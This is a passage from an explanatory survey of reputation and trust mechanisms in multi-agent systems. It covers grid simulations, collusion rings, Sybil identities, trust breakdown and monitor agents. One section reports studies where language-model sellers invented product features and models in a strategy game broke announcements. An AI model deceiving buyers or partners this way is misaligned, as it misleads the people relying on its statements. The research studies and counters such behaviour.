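How much a stricter policy harms honest newcomers depends on the network, and few researchers have measured it. *Defending Autonomous Agents Against Attacks in Multi-Agent Systems Using Norms* (Kantert, Edenhofer and colleagues, 2015) measured this harm in the simulated grid.

Agents there start with a reputation slightly above zero. Under one norm, a worker gets a bad rating if it refuses a job from an agent whose reputation is above a threshold. The threshold is normally low enough to protect newcomers. Kantert and colleagues tested raising it above the starting reputation, so that workers can refuse newcomers without penalty but still earn a good rating for serving them.

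In each run, 100 new agents joined 200 honest ones. The newcomers were all honest, all free-riders or all egoists. The researchers measured how long honest newcomers took to reach the speedup they would eventually have had under the usual norm, and how long it was before offenders had a speedup of 1 or less. They ran each of the 12 conditions 1,000 times. The table shows the average number of ticks, with standard deviations in brackets.

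| Newcomers | Load | Usual norm | Refusal allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Normal | 6,722 (568) | 8,946 (2,586) |
| Honest | Low | 6,837 (228) | 18,375 (6,099) |
| Free-riders | Normal | 8,842 (17,597) | 1,931 (57) |
| Free-riders | Low | 145,000 (0) | 8,038 (276) |
| Egoists | Normal | 3,034 (14,268) | 1,609 (62) |
| Egoists | Low | 41,178 (64,102) | 1,600 (0) |

Kantert's dissertation reprints these figures with the labels of the two low-load columns swapped; the table follows the 2015 paper.

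Under normal load, the change cut the time to isolate free-riders by 78 per cent. Honest newcomers took longer to integrate, by 33 per cent under normal load and 169 per cent under low load. Without the change, however, the community under low load had still not isolated free-riders when the researchers stopped the runs after 145,000 ticks. The likely reason is that workers with short queues are less selective about whom they serve.

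#### What the spread reveals

The standard deviation for free-riders under the usual norm and normal load is twice the average. Times can't be negative, so a few very slow runs must have raised the average. If those runs all reached the limit of 145,000 ticks, about 16 in 1,000 would explain most of the spread, and the other runs would have averaged roughly 6,600 ticks. On that assumption, the change still shortened a typical run by about 70 per cent.

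The change seems to have made no difference for egoists in most runs. Their averages and standard deviations under the usual norm are exactly what they would be if every run ended either after 1,600 ticks, the length of one job, or at the limit. In that case, 10 runs in 1,000 would have reached the limit under normal load and 276 under low load. In all the others, the community would have isolated the egoists after their first job, just as it did when workers could refuse newcomers. Kantert and colleagues write that most runs under low load failed to isolate the egoists, but the published figures suggest that a little over a quarter did.

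#### When to use the stricter norm

The results support Kantert and colleagues' recommendation to make it easier to refuse newcomers during an attack and to drop this policy afterwards. An elected monitor would change the norm and would have to recognise the attack quickly. In the experiment, the norm changed as soon as the attackers arrived, so the figures don't include any detection delay.

No run mixed honest newcomers with offenders. A community under attack might take longer to integrate honest newcomers than the table suggests, since workers would have no record to tell the two apart.

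The offenders also kept their names, so they stayed isolated and the community could safely return to its usual norm. If free-riders could whitewash, rejoining under new names, they would come back as soon as the usual norm returned. The stricter norm would then have to become permanent, and honest newcomers would always face the longer wait.

### Letting offenders back in

Readmission can make whitewashing less attractive. If an offender can return on the same terms as a newcomer, it gains nothing by changing its name, and the community keeps the offender's record. In Friedman and Resnick's scheme, for example, a player that breaks the rules starts again as a newcomer and pays dues once more. Where agents can't change their names, readmission still matters because it is the only way back for an honest agent that the community excluded by mistake.

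#### Forgiveness and honest reports

Forgiveness also affects whether victims speak up. In Ali and Miller's earlier example, Ann cheats Bob. Because exclusion is permanent, Bob is tempted to hide this from Carol so that he can cheat her. In their model, two partners who meet each choose an effort *a*, which takes *a*² from the one who makes it and gives the other *a* + *a*². Each gains *a* if both make the effort, but a member that cheats by making none gains *a* + *a*² from a partner who does.

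Suppose an isolated pair can sustain an effort of 2 at most, so that three members who had to report everything could sustain 4. If reports are voluntary but Ann expects Bob to warn Carol, Ann would cheat at any effort above about 2.6, because she might reach Carol before Bob does and cheat her too. But Bob would not warn Carol at an effort of 2.6. If he reports Ann, he and Carol can only work together as an isolated pair, which is worth 2 to him today and 4 in the future. If he stays silent and cheats Carol, he gains about 9.2 at once.

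Temporary exclusion weakens this temptation, because if Bob cheated Carol he would become an offender too, and might still be awaiting forgiveness when Ann returns. This works in Ali and Miller's scheme because each offender returns at its own random time. If all offenders returned together, Bob could cheat Carol and come back at the same moment as Ann, and the scheme would do no better than isolated pairs. Their proof covers communities of four or more sufficiently patient members. For three members, they describe an alternative in which an offender earns forgiveness by working while its partner does nothing, similar to the dues required of newcomers.

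Permanent exclusion can work if everyone can see that two members, Ann and Bob, met and both can prove what happened, because others can then infer an offence from their silence. Ali and Miller show that a public record of the meeting is not enough if members can lie about what happened, since Ann and Bob would both claim that all went well. Blockchain payments seem closer to this second case, because they prove that two agents did business but not that the work was any good.

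#### A second chance for network nodes

Kantert tested second chances in a simulated network of about 26 battery-powered sensors. The sensors passed their data from neighbour to neighbour until it reached a central node. Malicious sensors helped set up the routes, then dropped all the data that others sent through them. The central node regularly announced how many packets had arrived from each sensor, so a sensor could work out whether the neighbour it used was reliable and switch to another if it wasn't.

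The attack began after 160 rounds and ended after about 340, and Kantert averaged results over 20 runs. With standard routing, only about 30 per cent of packets arrived during the attack. With trust-based routing, delivery recovered to over 95 per cent within about 60 rounds. The sensors routed packets around the attackers, which required more transmissions.

After the attack, the sensors kept using the detours. Because their new neighbours delivered everything, they did not retry the old ones and never detected that the shorter routes were safe. Traffic stayed near 107 transmissions per round, a third more than the roughly 80 before the attack, and the unnecessary transmissions drained the sensors' batteries.

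Kantert therefore added a rule for second chances. If a sensor's current neighbour delivers every packet but another neighbour offers a better connection, the sensor sends one or two packets through that other neighbour. If everything arrives in that round, the other neighbour gets a good rating and may become the regular route again. If not, the sensor does nothing and may try again later. With this rule, delivery still recovered during the attack, and traffic fell back to about 80 soon after it ended.

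The trials are safe because they risk only one or two packets, and only when everything else is working. A grid could similarly send one work unit to an excluded worker and a copy to a trusted one. The test of forgiveness was easy, however, because the attackers dropped every packet during the attack and behaved perfectly afterwards. An egoist that falsifies one result in five would pass a two-unit trial 64 per cent of the time, and a strategic agent could pass whenever it chose to. Guarding against such agents would require a much longer trial for readmitted members, with checks on their work throughout.

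## False ratings, collusion and multiplied identities

A community uses ratings to decide whom to admit, exclude and readmit, so an offender may gain more by corrupting the ratings than by behaving well. It can lie about others, arrange for others to praise it, or frighten its victims out of reporting it. It can also register under many names and use them to praise itself.

### Four ways to corrupt ratings

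| Attack | What the attacker does | Defence | What the defence leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slander | Gives honest agents bad ratings | Accept ratings only for proven dealings, and count each rater once | A real partner can still lie |
| Retaliation | Answers every bad rating with another | Keep both ratings sealed until both are in | An offender can still rate all its victims badly |
| Mutual praise | Exchanges good ratings with accomplices | Look for groups that outsiders rate much lower | A ring that treats outsiders fairly well |
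| Many identities | Rates itself under other names | Certify identities, or limit how much trust can reach unknown ones | Trust that the attacker has really earned |

Slander is easy when a community accepts ratings without proof that a dealing took place. An agent with 18 good dealings and no bad ones has a beta score of 19 ÷ 20, or 0.95. If a rival sends in 20 invented bad ratings, the score falls to 19 ÷ 40, or about 0.48, which is worse than a newcomer's 0.5. Suppose the community instead requires proof of each dealing and counts each rater only once. The rival then has to deal with the agent before rating it, and can add only one bad rating. If the 18 good ratings came from different partners, the score falls only to 19 ÷ 21, or 0.90. However, counting each rater once makes extra identities more valuable, since each one counts as another rater.

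Retaliation discourages honest reports. If Bob gives Ann a bad rating and she sees it before rating him, she can give him one in return. Agents that expect this will keep quiet about offences. Sealing both ratings until both have arrived, or until a deadline passes, removes the threat. Ann's rating can then no longer depend on Bob's, so he can't avoid a bad one by keeping quiet.

Hazard and Singh, in *An Architectural Approach to Combining Trust and Reputation*, classify attacks by the stage of a transaction at which they occur. Some of these attacks exploit reputation without starting from a false rating. An agent can misbehave while impersonating a competitor, so that the competitor gets the blame. It can also claim that an earlier transaction went wrong and demand compensation before continuing the relationship. Digital signatures make the first attack harder, and a shared record of what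 each side delivered helps against the second.

### Finding rings of mutual praise

In the Trusted Desktop Grid, a group of free-riders can pretend to work for one another and exchange good ratings for it. Honest agents see their high reputations and accept their jobs, while the free-riders refuse everyone outside the group. In 2016, Kantert, Kauder and colleagues, in *Detecting Colluding Attackers in Distributed Grid Systems*, tried to find such rings from the ratings alone. An elected monitor draws a graph in which the strength of each link is the average rating between two agents. It then applies Markov clustering, a method that follows an imaginary walker along the links and repeats two steps:

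1. Let the walker take more steps, so that it spreads out from where it started.
2. Raise each probability to a power and rescale, so that strong links become stronger and weak ones fade.

With a power of 2, for example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. After several rounds, the walker can no longer cross between weakly linked groups, and the graph splits into clusters.

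Kantert and colleagues ran the simulation 50 times with 90 honest agents and 10 colluding free-riders. They scored each result from 0 to 1 by how well the clusters matched the real groups. For the colluders, the score reached 0.94 after 55,000 time steps when the graph ignored the direction of each rating. It stayed at or below 0.30 when the graph kept the direction, and below 0.27 when the graph showed who had worked for whom. A different clustering method scored about 0.5.

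These scores are only a rough guide, because the formula printed in the paper can't have produced them. It gives 0 for the ideal result, in which one cluster contains all the colluders and nobody else. For a group of ten, it also can't exceed 0.9.

Cluster detection can also flag honest trust communities, because their members deal mainly with one another and rate one another well, just as colluding agents do. Ratings from outsiders are needed to tell the two apart.

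#### Separating colluders from mediocre agents

*Using Trust and Reputation for Detecting Groups of Colluded Agents* (Cotronei, Giuffrè and colleagues, 2024) defines colluders as agents that give one another high trust but receive low trust from everyone else. Low reputation alone isn't enough to identify them, because honest agents that do mediocre work have low reputations too. Detection is harder when several rings are active, since one ring can hide another by praising it.

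Their method first groups agents that trust each other to a similar degree, then computes each agent's reputation from the table of trust values, as EigenTrust does. It removes any group whose average reputation is at or below a threshold, recomputes the reputations of the remaining agents, and repeats until every remaining group is above the threshold. The paper's example has eight agents in four pairs and a threshold of 0.11.

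| Pair | Trust in each other | Average trust from the other six | Reputation at first | Reputation after removing 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.06 | – |
| 7 and 8 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

Agents 3 and 4 start with the same reputation as agents 7 and 8, who are honest but unremarkable. Much of the reputation of 3 and 4 comes from agents 5 and 6, who each rate them 0.95. Once the method removes 5 and 6, the reputation of 3 and 4 falls below the threshold and that of 7 and 8 rises. Agents 1 and 2 also rate each other 0.9, but they stay because most of the other agents trust them as well.

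In simulations with 10,000 agents, a quarter of them malicious, 97 per cent of the agents flagged by the new method were colluders, compared with 77 per cent for an earlier method that the same researchers had adapted from EigenTrust. If both methods caught nearly all of the 2,500 colluders, the older one would have wrongly flagged about 750 honest agents and the new one about 80. The gap was wider when there were fewer colluders. The new method took about 1,700 seconds and the older one just over 100, but the extra time is a small drawback if each flagged agent faces exclusion.

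Cotronei and colleagues acknowledge that an administrator has to choose the threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.13 would have removed the honest agents 7 and 8 in the first round, while 0.09 would have left agents 3 and 4 in the network. The right value also depends on the size of the network. Reputations add up to 1, so the average is 0.125 among eight agents and 0.0001 among 10,000.

### Many identities under one owner

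In a Sybil attack, one party uses many identities to gain influence or false praise, so it can form a collusion ring without accomplices. Douceur (2002) pointed out in *The Sybil Attack* that such identities undermine redundancy, the usual protection against faulty or hostile machines.

Suppose a submitter sends each work unit to three workers chosen at random and accepts the answer that at least two of them give. An attacker with one identity can never win this vote alone. With 10 of the network's 100 identities, the attacker holds a majority in 2.6 per cent of the groups. If the same attacker adds identities until it has 90, matching the 90 honest ones, it decides half of all results.

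The submitter could try to test whether identities are separate by giving each one a puzzle that takes an ordinary machine a minute. An attacker with a machine 50 times as fast could solve 50 puzzles in that minute and pass as 50 agents. Unless the submitter tests all the identities at once, even an ordinary machine can answer for one after another. Douceur concluded that, without a logically central authority to certify identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination.

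Making identities harder to obtain can still reduce the number of false ones. Traupman, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes systems that require new users to spend computing time or pass a test that is hard for programs. Such a test makes no sense in a community whose honest members are programs. Requiring computing time, like charging an entry fee, may keep out honest newcomers, in this case those with slow machines.

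#### Why a score that treats all identities alike fails

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no useful score that treats all identities alike can prevent agents from gaining an advantage through false identities. Such a score depends only on the pattern of ratings, so two agents who swapped all their ratings would also swap scores. The plain average and the beta score both work this way.

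An attacker can exploit a reputation formula that ignores agents' names by copying the whole network. Suppose Zoe has the best reputation among 100 agents. The attacker registers 100 new identities, one for each agent, and has them rate one another exactly as the originals did. The network now consists of two identical halves with no ratings between them. The formula can't distinguish Zoe from her copy, so it must give both the same score. The attacker now owns an identity that ties with the best agent, although no honest agent has ever dealt with it. Among formulas that ignore names, only one that gives every agent the same score avoids this, and it is useless for choosing partners.

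Real attackers can use much simpler patterns. An agent with three good and three bad dealings has a beta score of 0.5. If it gives itself 94 good ratings under other names, its score rises to 98 ÷ 102, or 0.96.

#### Measuring trust from a starting point

The copying trick fails if the formula measures trust outwards from an agent that the observer has reason to trust. The attacker can copy that agent's ratings but not its role as the starting point. No trust passes from the original half of the network to the copy, so every identity in the copy scores zero. This defence doesn't need a central authority, because an observer can use itself as the starting point.

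EigenTrust reserves a tenth of all trust for its pre-trusted peers. If it instead shared that tenth equally among all identities, a closed ring, whose members trust only each other, would end up with a share of trust equal to its share of identities, so 100 false names beside 100 honest ones would hold half. With pre-trusted peers, such a ring ends up with no trust unless honest peers give it some.

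If they do, extra identities still help. Suppose honest peers pass a small amount of trust, *f*, to an attacker each round. On its own, the attacker ends up with a score of 0.9f. If it creates a second identity and the two trust only each other, its score is

0.9f ÷ (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 4.7f

and the second identity gets about 4.3f. The trust circulates between them instead of moving on. The pre-trusted peers limit what the ring can gain, but the attacker has still multiplied its score by five with a single false name.

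A flow limit prevents false identities from multiplying trust among themselves. Each link can carry only a certain amount of trust, as a pipe carries water, and an agent's score is the most that can flow to it from a chosen starting agent. Suppose A trusts B with 5 units and D with 2, B trusts C with 3, and D trusts C with 4. From A's point of view, C scores 5, because 3 units can arrive through B and 2 through D. Now suppose the only link into an attacker's cluster of false identities comes from C, which trusts the attacker with 1 unit. The false identities can give one another a thousand units each, but none of them can score above 1. Traupman cites a scheme by Feldman and colleagues that forms reputations from such flows.

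The limit applies to each score separately, so a thousand false identities could each score 1 and all submit work if A accepts jobs from anyone with that score. To prevent this, A has to require a higher score or calculate one flow to all of them together, so that the whole cluster shares a single unit. Both remedies also affect honest newcomers whose only link to A is equally weak.

Flow limits don't protect against misplaced trust. A strategic agent that has earned 5 units through good conduct can pass them to its false identities, each of which can then score up to 5. Different observers also get different scores for the same agent, so a community that uses flow limits can't publish a single score for each agent.

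### Duplicating work according to reputation

When checking results takes a lot of work, even an honest submitter can give false ratings. The submitter compares several copies of a result and rewards whoever agrees with the majority, so colluders can earn good ratings by returning the same wrong answer. Kantert tested this in the film-rendering simulation described earlier.

The number of copies depends on each worker's reputation, which runs from 0 to 1 here:

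copies = lowest number × reputation + highest number × (1 − reputation)

With limits of 1.5 and 5, a worker with a reputation of 0.6 needs 1.5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.4 = 2.9 copies. The program rounds this at random, giving three copies nine times out of ten and two otherwise. The main experiments used limits of 1.1 and 3, so a worker with a perfect reputation needs 1.1 copies, and about nine in ten of its frames go unchecked. The system also balances distrusted workers with trusted ones in each group.

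The reference system was BURP, the volunteer system that sends each frame to two random workers and retries if their results differ. The table shows how many frames per second each system accepted.

| Attackers among 100 workers | BURP | Kantert's system | Accepted frames that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.9 | 72.2 | 100% in both |
| 20 with differing false results | 26.7 | 56.8 | 100% in both |
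| 20 colluders with matching false results | 27.9 | 56.4 | 100% in Kantert's system, fewer in BURP |

BURP accepted slightly more frames per second from colluders than from independent attackers because some of the extra frames were false. Two random workers are both honest in 64 per cent of cases and both colluders in 4 per cent. BURP accepts the result in either case, so about 6 per cent of the frames it accepts should be wrong. One of Kantert's simpler variants, which sorted workers by reputation without balancing the groups, also had a higher rate than the main system under collusion, at 57.3 frames per second, partly because it accepted false frames.

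Independent attackers slow BURP down more as their numbers grow. When they made up 60 per cent of workers, BURP needed nearly ten copies of each frame on average, while Kantert's system needed only 1.1. The attackers' wrong results never match each other, so they can't win a vote, and Kantert's system soon gives those workers little to do.

#### When colluders are the majority

The system cannot independently check which result is correct. It calculates trust from votes and uses that trust to choose the next voters, so the initial votes determine which way reputations move.

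In a random group of three, a worker is on the winning side if at least one of the other two agrees with it. If a share *p* of workers collude, an honest worker wins with probability 1 − p², and a colluder with probability 1 − (1 − p)². The table compares these probabilities with the final reputations in a version of Kantert's system that allows up to five copies.

| Colluders | Honest worker wins | Colluder wins | Final reputation, honest | Final reputation, colluders |
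|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 84% | 64% | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| 60% | 64% | 84% | 0.24 | 0.76 |

With 40 per cent colluders, honest workers win somewhat more often, so their reputations rise. The system then uses these workers to outvote the colluders, which widens the gap. With 60 per cent, the same process raises the colluders' reputations and lowers those of honest workers. Nearly all results were correct with up to 50 per cent colluders, but above that the system did worse than BURP. By the calculation above, BURP would still get about 31 per cent of frames right with 60 per cent colluders, because it ignores reputation and sometimes chooses two honest workers.

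The result at exactly 50 per cent is surprising because a vote then gives neither side an advantage, so colluders should have won about half of the runs. The averages and their small spread imply that honest workers won nearly all of them. Something else in the simulation must have favoured the honest workers, but Kantert doesn't identify it. A designer should therefore assume that the safe limit is somewhat below half.

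#### Colluders that wait

Colluders can do more damage if they earn good reputations before they attack. In one experiment, 20 per cent of the workers behaved well for 60 seconds and then began returning matching false results. The share of correct frames in Kantert's system fell to about 85 per cent and took 1,400 seconds to recover. A version that always requested at least two copies recovered in 300 seconds. BURP averaged 96 per cent correct frames throughout.

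The attackers then alternated between 60 seconds of good behaviour and 60 seconds of attack, too fast for the system to identify them. During attacks, only 80 to 85 per cent of accepted frames were correct, compared with 95 per cent for BURP. Kantert designed this pattern as a worst case. The published curves for both experiments show single runs.

Random duplication did better here because an agent's past conduct cannot reduce it. A community that expects patient colluders could keep a minimum of two copies for everyone, though it would lose most of the gain in speed. It could also, as Kantert suggests, recompute the earlier work of any agent it later exposes, but this helps only if nobody has already relied on the false results.

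### Attacks on explicit communities

An explicit community is a more attractive target than an open grid because its members don't duplicate one another's work. A member can pass off a false result without an accomplice, whereas in the rendering grid most false frames from distrusted workers are accepted only if they win a vote. In *Advanced Attacks to Trusted Communities in Multi-agent Systems*, Edenhofer, Kantert and colleagues (2014) studied attacks on such communities and countermeasures in a simulated desktop grid, and reported that even advanced attacks could be recognised quickly and successfully. As in the other grid simulations, the evidence covers only attacks the researchers thought of.

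Attackers can also exploit the election of a manager. According to Edenhofer and colleagues, members may elect the agent with the highest or lowest identification number, or favour one with a high reputation. If agents can choose their own numbers, an attacker can pick the winning one. Electing the most reputable member avoids this, but it gives colluding agents a reason to inflate each other's ratings, since the manager controls invitations and expulsions. A random draw among long-standing members would be harder to manipulate, provided that each owner has only one identity.

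#### Accusations

In 2015, the researchers added a procedure that lets members accuse one another, for example after receiving a false result. An accusation makes the manager more likely to watch the accused member, but the manager can expel members only for offences it has seen itself.

This separation protects honest members from slander. Ten colluders can accuse an honest worker as often as they like, but nothing happens to it if it completes its work while the manager is watching. If a certain number of accusations led to expulsion, the same ten could remove anyone they chose.

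False accusations can still waste the manager's attention. Suppose a community has 10 offenders and the manager can watch 10 members at a time. If honest members accuse only the offenders, the manager can watch all of them continuously. If the offenders accuse 40 honest members just as often, there are 50 suspects, and on average only two of the 10 members the manager watches are offenders. Detection then takes about five times as long. The manager could give less weight to accusations from members whose earlier accusations led to nothing, but honest victims of an agent that cheats only occasionally would lose credibility too.

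The procedure also depends on the manager recognising offences, and a false result is harder to recognise than a refused work unit.

### Language-model agents that lie

An online marketplace often can't check what its sellers claim. It sees only complaints, some of which satisfied buyers file by mistake. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which language models wrote product listings and competed for buyers. Telling the models to be honest had little effect. Under competitive pressure, between 63 and 80 per cent of the features they added to listings were false.

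Yang and colleagues proposed a penalty that lowers a seller's reputation only when complaints exceed an allowance for mistakes:

penalty = strength × (1 + 3.6 × reputation) × (complaint rate − 0.075)

The penalty is zero if the complaint rate is below 7.5 per cent. Honest sellers receive mistaken complaints at a rate of about 5 per cent, so they lose nothing. The penalty increases with reputation, on the assumption that buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely and so complain less often when it lies. At the same complaint rate, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much as one with a reputation of zero.

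In a comparison covering four models from 2024 and 2025, honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 89 to 96 per cent under five other penalties, including one based on the beta score. A seller that calculated perfectly how much it could lie within the allowance would mislead about 2 per cent of buyers. When the researchers told models to try this, the models lied too much, lost their reputations and misled 24 to 35 per cent of buyers.

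The penalty limited the liars' sales but hardly changed what the models wrote. The models became much more honest only when the program also added a short note after each fall in reputation, reminding them to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider what might have reduced either one. In a version that kept the lesson in memory, the share of false features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the others. The note is a doubtful safeguard against malicious sellers, because it is part of the seller's own program and an owner who profits from lying could leave it out.

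Yang and colleagues leave colluding sellers to future work but, judging by the formula, slander could be a serious problem. An honest seller with 1,000 buyers receives about 50 mistaken complaints. Rivals could add 25 false ones without effect, but 100 would raise the complaint rate to 15 per cent and trigger a penalty. The penalty would be harshest for a victim with an excellent reputation. The marketplace would at least have to accept complaints only from real buyers and limit how many one owner could make.

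#### A record of broken announcements

Reputation does not necessarily make agents more truthful, even when the record is accurate. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), 20 agents running on GPT-5 mini built industries and armies, attacked their neighbours and drew on a shared natural resource. If the resource ran out, everyone lost. Agents announced whom they would attack next, if anyone, and the program compared each announcement with what the agent then did.

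Agents broke 44 per cent of their announcements when the instructions did not mention lying, and 65 per cent when the instructions allowed it. Most broken announcements were empty threats or attacks on a different target. Agents promised peace and then attacked in only about 0.4 to 2 per cent of announcements. Counting every broken announcement as a lie probably overstates deception, because an agent may have changed its plan as the situation developed.

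In some runs, agents also saw how truthful each neighbour had been in the past. The overall rate of broken announcements stayed about the same, but false promises of peace became rarer and more of the resource survived. Without permission to lie, agents who saw this record had 54 per cent of the resource left at the end, compared with 40 per cent for agents who did not. With permission to lie, they had 61 per cent left, compared with 46 per cent.

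The resource ran out in 13 per cent of runs without the record and in none with it. The published percentages fit 4 runs out of 30 and none out of 30, a difference that could be chance. The number of attacks hardly changed, but the record may have helped agents judge which threats to take seriously. The experiment didn't test this directly. The program compiled the record itself, so agents could not slander one another or invent praise.

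## When honest agents start to exclude one another

Negative ratings can mislead a community even when nobody lies. If an honest agent refuses a free-rider's job, the free-rider can truthfully report the refusal, which lowers the honest agent's reputation. When many free-riders do this at once, honest agents can lose so much reputation that they begin to refuse one another too. Researchers on the Trusted Desktop Grid call this state a trust breakdown.

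### How a breakdown spreads

Kantert's dissertation says that honest agents quickly detect a limited number of free-riders that act separately, and simply stop dealing with them. A breakdown starts when a large group joins at once:

1. The free-riders submit jobs and refuse all the work that others offer them.
2. Honest agents notice this and refuse the free-riders' jobs.
3. Each free-rider gives a bad rating to every agent that refused it.
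4. The reputations of honest agents fall below the level that others require of a partner.
5. Honest agents refuse one another's jobs and give one another bad ratings for it, so their reputations fall further.
6. Every agent ends up computing only its own work.

Each refusal is reasonable given what the agent knows. The harm comes from many agents refusing at once, which no agent can see from its own dealings.

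Suppose an honest agent has 20 ratings of 1 from honest partners, so its average is 1. It then refuses 15 jobs from free-riders and gets a rating of −1 for each:

(20 − 15) ÷ 35 = 0.14

If its honest partners deal only with agents that score at least 0.2, they now refuse it too. The weighted score gives the same result, because all the ratings are the same size. To stay at 0.2, an agent needs three good ratings for every two bad ones.

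Free-riders can produce bad ratings quickly, because a submitter keeps asking workers until it has placed all its units or has nobody left to ask. An honest agent with a ten-unit job can stop after ten acceptances, and it gives ten good ratings. A free-rider that everyone refuses asks every agent, so among 100 honest agents a single job can lead to 100 bad ratings, one for each of them.

Honest agents keep earning good ratings in the meantime, but this may not be enough. If every agent submits one ten-unit job per period, an honest agent earns ten good ratings per period on average, and gets one bad rating from each refused free-rider. With *F* free-riders, its score moves towards

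(10 − F) ÷ (10 + F)

which is below 0.2 if there are seven or more. The number of honest agents makes no difference, because a larger community also gives each free-rider more agents to ask and rate. This assumes that free-riders have every honest agent on their lists, keep asking them all, and that all their ratings count.

The decline is more gradual in Kantert's grid, where agents prefer partners with scores above a threshold but will deal with those between zero and the threshold if they can't find anyone better. They refuse only agents with negative scores. If all honest agents drop to 0.14 together, they can still work for one another. Other agents would start refusing the agent in the example after its 21st bad rating.

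### Which refusals should count

If the community ignores bad ratings for justified refusals, the 15 ratings from free-riders drop out and the honest agent's average returns to 20 ÷ 20 = 1. But the community can't ignore ratings for all refusals, because refusals are its main evidence against free-riders. Its members have to agree on which refusals were justified.

Honest agents may disagree if each relies on its own experience, as they did in simulations by Pires and colleagues where every agent kept its own opinions.

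With a shared reputation, everyone can apply the same rule, for example that a worker may refuse any agent that scores below a threshold. But the rule depends on the scores that the attack distorts. New free-riders start with a reputation slightly above zero. If the threshold is lower than that, the first honest agents to refuse them break the rule, and by that rule they deserve their bad ratings. Later, if an honest agent's score drops below the threshold, everyone may refuse that agent. Agents that refuse it keep their reputations, which stops the bad ratings from spreading, but the honest agent stays excluded.

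The community could instead give less weight to ratings from agents with low reputations, as Jøsang and Ismail do. If a free-rider's rating counts a tenth as much as an honest agent's, the score in the example is (20 − 1.5) ÷ (20 + 1.5), or 0.86. Nobody has to judge individual refusals, but the free-riders' reputations must fall before the honest agents' do. If both have fallen equally, all ratings have the same weight again and the score returns to 0.14.

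The ant-inspired scheme avoids this kind of breakdown because workers carry their own ratings and can discard bad ones given by free-riders, though they can also discard bad ratings they deserve.

### Overload without an attacker

Too much honest work can also set off the spiral. Agents gain speed by using machines that would otherwise be idle, so they gain nothing when all the machines are busy. If 100 agents each submit a ten-unit job at the same moment, each of the 100 machines has ten units to process. The last results arrive after 10,000 steps of computing and 250 of communication. An agent working alone would need 10,000 steps, so the speedup is 0.98. Kantert points out that agents in this position may leave and do their own work.

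Workers can keep their queues short by refusing some of the units, but they then get bad ratings. If an agent refuses a share *r* of requests and completes the rest, its score is

(1 − r) − r = 1 − 2r

so it falls below 0.2 once it refuses more than 40 per cent. An honest submitter that can't place its units asks everyone on its list, just as a refused free-rider does, which makes refusals more common still. When the queues clear, the bad ratings remain. Agents that first refused one another because they were busy may then continue to do so because of their reputations.

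A worker can defend a refusal by naming the submitters it is working for. This seems practical for a few disputed refusals, but in a general overload a third party might have to check dozens of them for every job.

Kantert suggests reducing the load by urging agents to temporarily submit less work than they process. In the example, half of the agents could wait to submit until the other half's 500 units are finished. The half that goes first would get its results after 5,250 steps, a speedup of 1.9. The half that waits would get its results after 10,250 steps, the same as if everyone had submitted at once. Nobody would be worse off, but the agents would have to take turns going first for the arrangement to be fair.

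### Whether a community recovers unaided

The grid researchers differ on whether a system recovers if nobody intervenes. *Implementing an Adaptive Higher Level Observer in Trusted Desktop Grid* (Kantert, Scharf and colleagues, 2014) says that isolating all the free-riders and restoring normal behaviour usually takes a relatively long time. Kantert and colleagues wrote in 2015 that recovery usually takes "a significant period". Both papers cite Steghöfer and colleagues, who discussed harmful emergent behaviour only in general terms and did not measure recovery. Kantert's dissertation, however, states that systems usually don't recover from a breakdown.

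Both views could be right, depending on how far the breakdown has gone. The honest agent with 20 good and 15 bad ratings needs only three more good ones to reach (23 − 15) ÷ 38 = 0.21, which is above the bar. It can earn them in a partial breakdown, when some submitters still ask it to work. In a complete breakdown nobody asks, so its score stays the same, because the grid changes scores only when new ratings arrive. If scores faded towards neutral over time, honest agents could start again, but free-riders would also get another chance.

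An explicit community formed before the attack protects its members somewhat, because they can work for one another and ignore everyone else. A new community can't form during a breakdown, since its founders first have to trust one another. Membership also doesn't help much against overload, when members are too busy to do the work they promised.

Kantert's dissertation proposes a way to measure recovery that could help settle the disagreement:

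robustness during an attack = utility during the attack ÷ utility over the same period without the attack

Suppose honest agents normally have a speedup of 10. During an attack of 100,000 steps, it falls to 2 for the first 40,000 steps and then recovers to 8. The average is 5.6, so robustness is 0.56. If the speedup stayed at 2 throughout, robustness would be 0.2. Kantert calls a system partially robust if it recovers only after the attack ends, and not robust at all if it stays at the low level even then. A system with a permanent trust breakdown is therefore not robust at all.

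### The elected monitor

Since agents can't recognise a breakdown from their own dealings, Kantert has them elect a network-wide monitor, which he calls the norm manager. It can only publish norms that change which conduct earns good or bad ratings. Agents remain free to break these norms and accept the resulting ratings.

The monitor repeatedly draws graphs of who has worked for whom and who trusts whom, calculates several measures for each agent, and groups agents that behave alike. If it detects a disturbance, it changes the norms and checks the effect.

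#### What the graphs measure

The monitor takes the ratings from the reputation system because watching every message could create a bottleneck in a large network. In the trust graph, an arrow runs from one agent to another if the first trusts the second strongly enough. Suppose A, B and C are honest and trust one another. F is a free-rider that trusts A and B because they worked for it when it was new, but nobody trusts F. The main measures for A and F are as follows.

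| Measure | What it counts | A | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige | Agents that trust it | 3 | 0 |
| Actor centrality | Agents it trusts | 2 | 2 |
| Degree centrality | Agents with which trust is mutual | 2 | 0 |
| Clustering coefficient | Share of possible links among those mutual partners that exist | 1 | 0 |

Two further measures, authority and hub scores, depend on each other. An agent has a high authority score if agents with high hub scores trust it, and a high hub score if it trusts agents with high authority scores. All scores start at 1, and the monitor updates them in turn. After one round, A and B have an authority score of 3, C has 2 and F has 0. The hub scores are then 5 for A and B, and 6 for C and F. F has a high hub score because it trusts A and B, so only its authority score shows that the other agents don't trust it.

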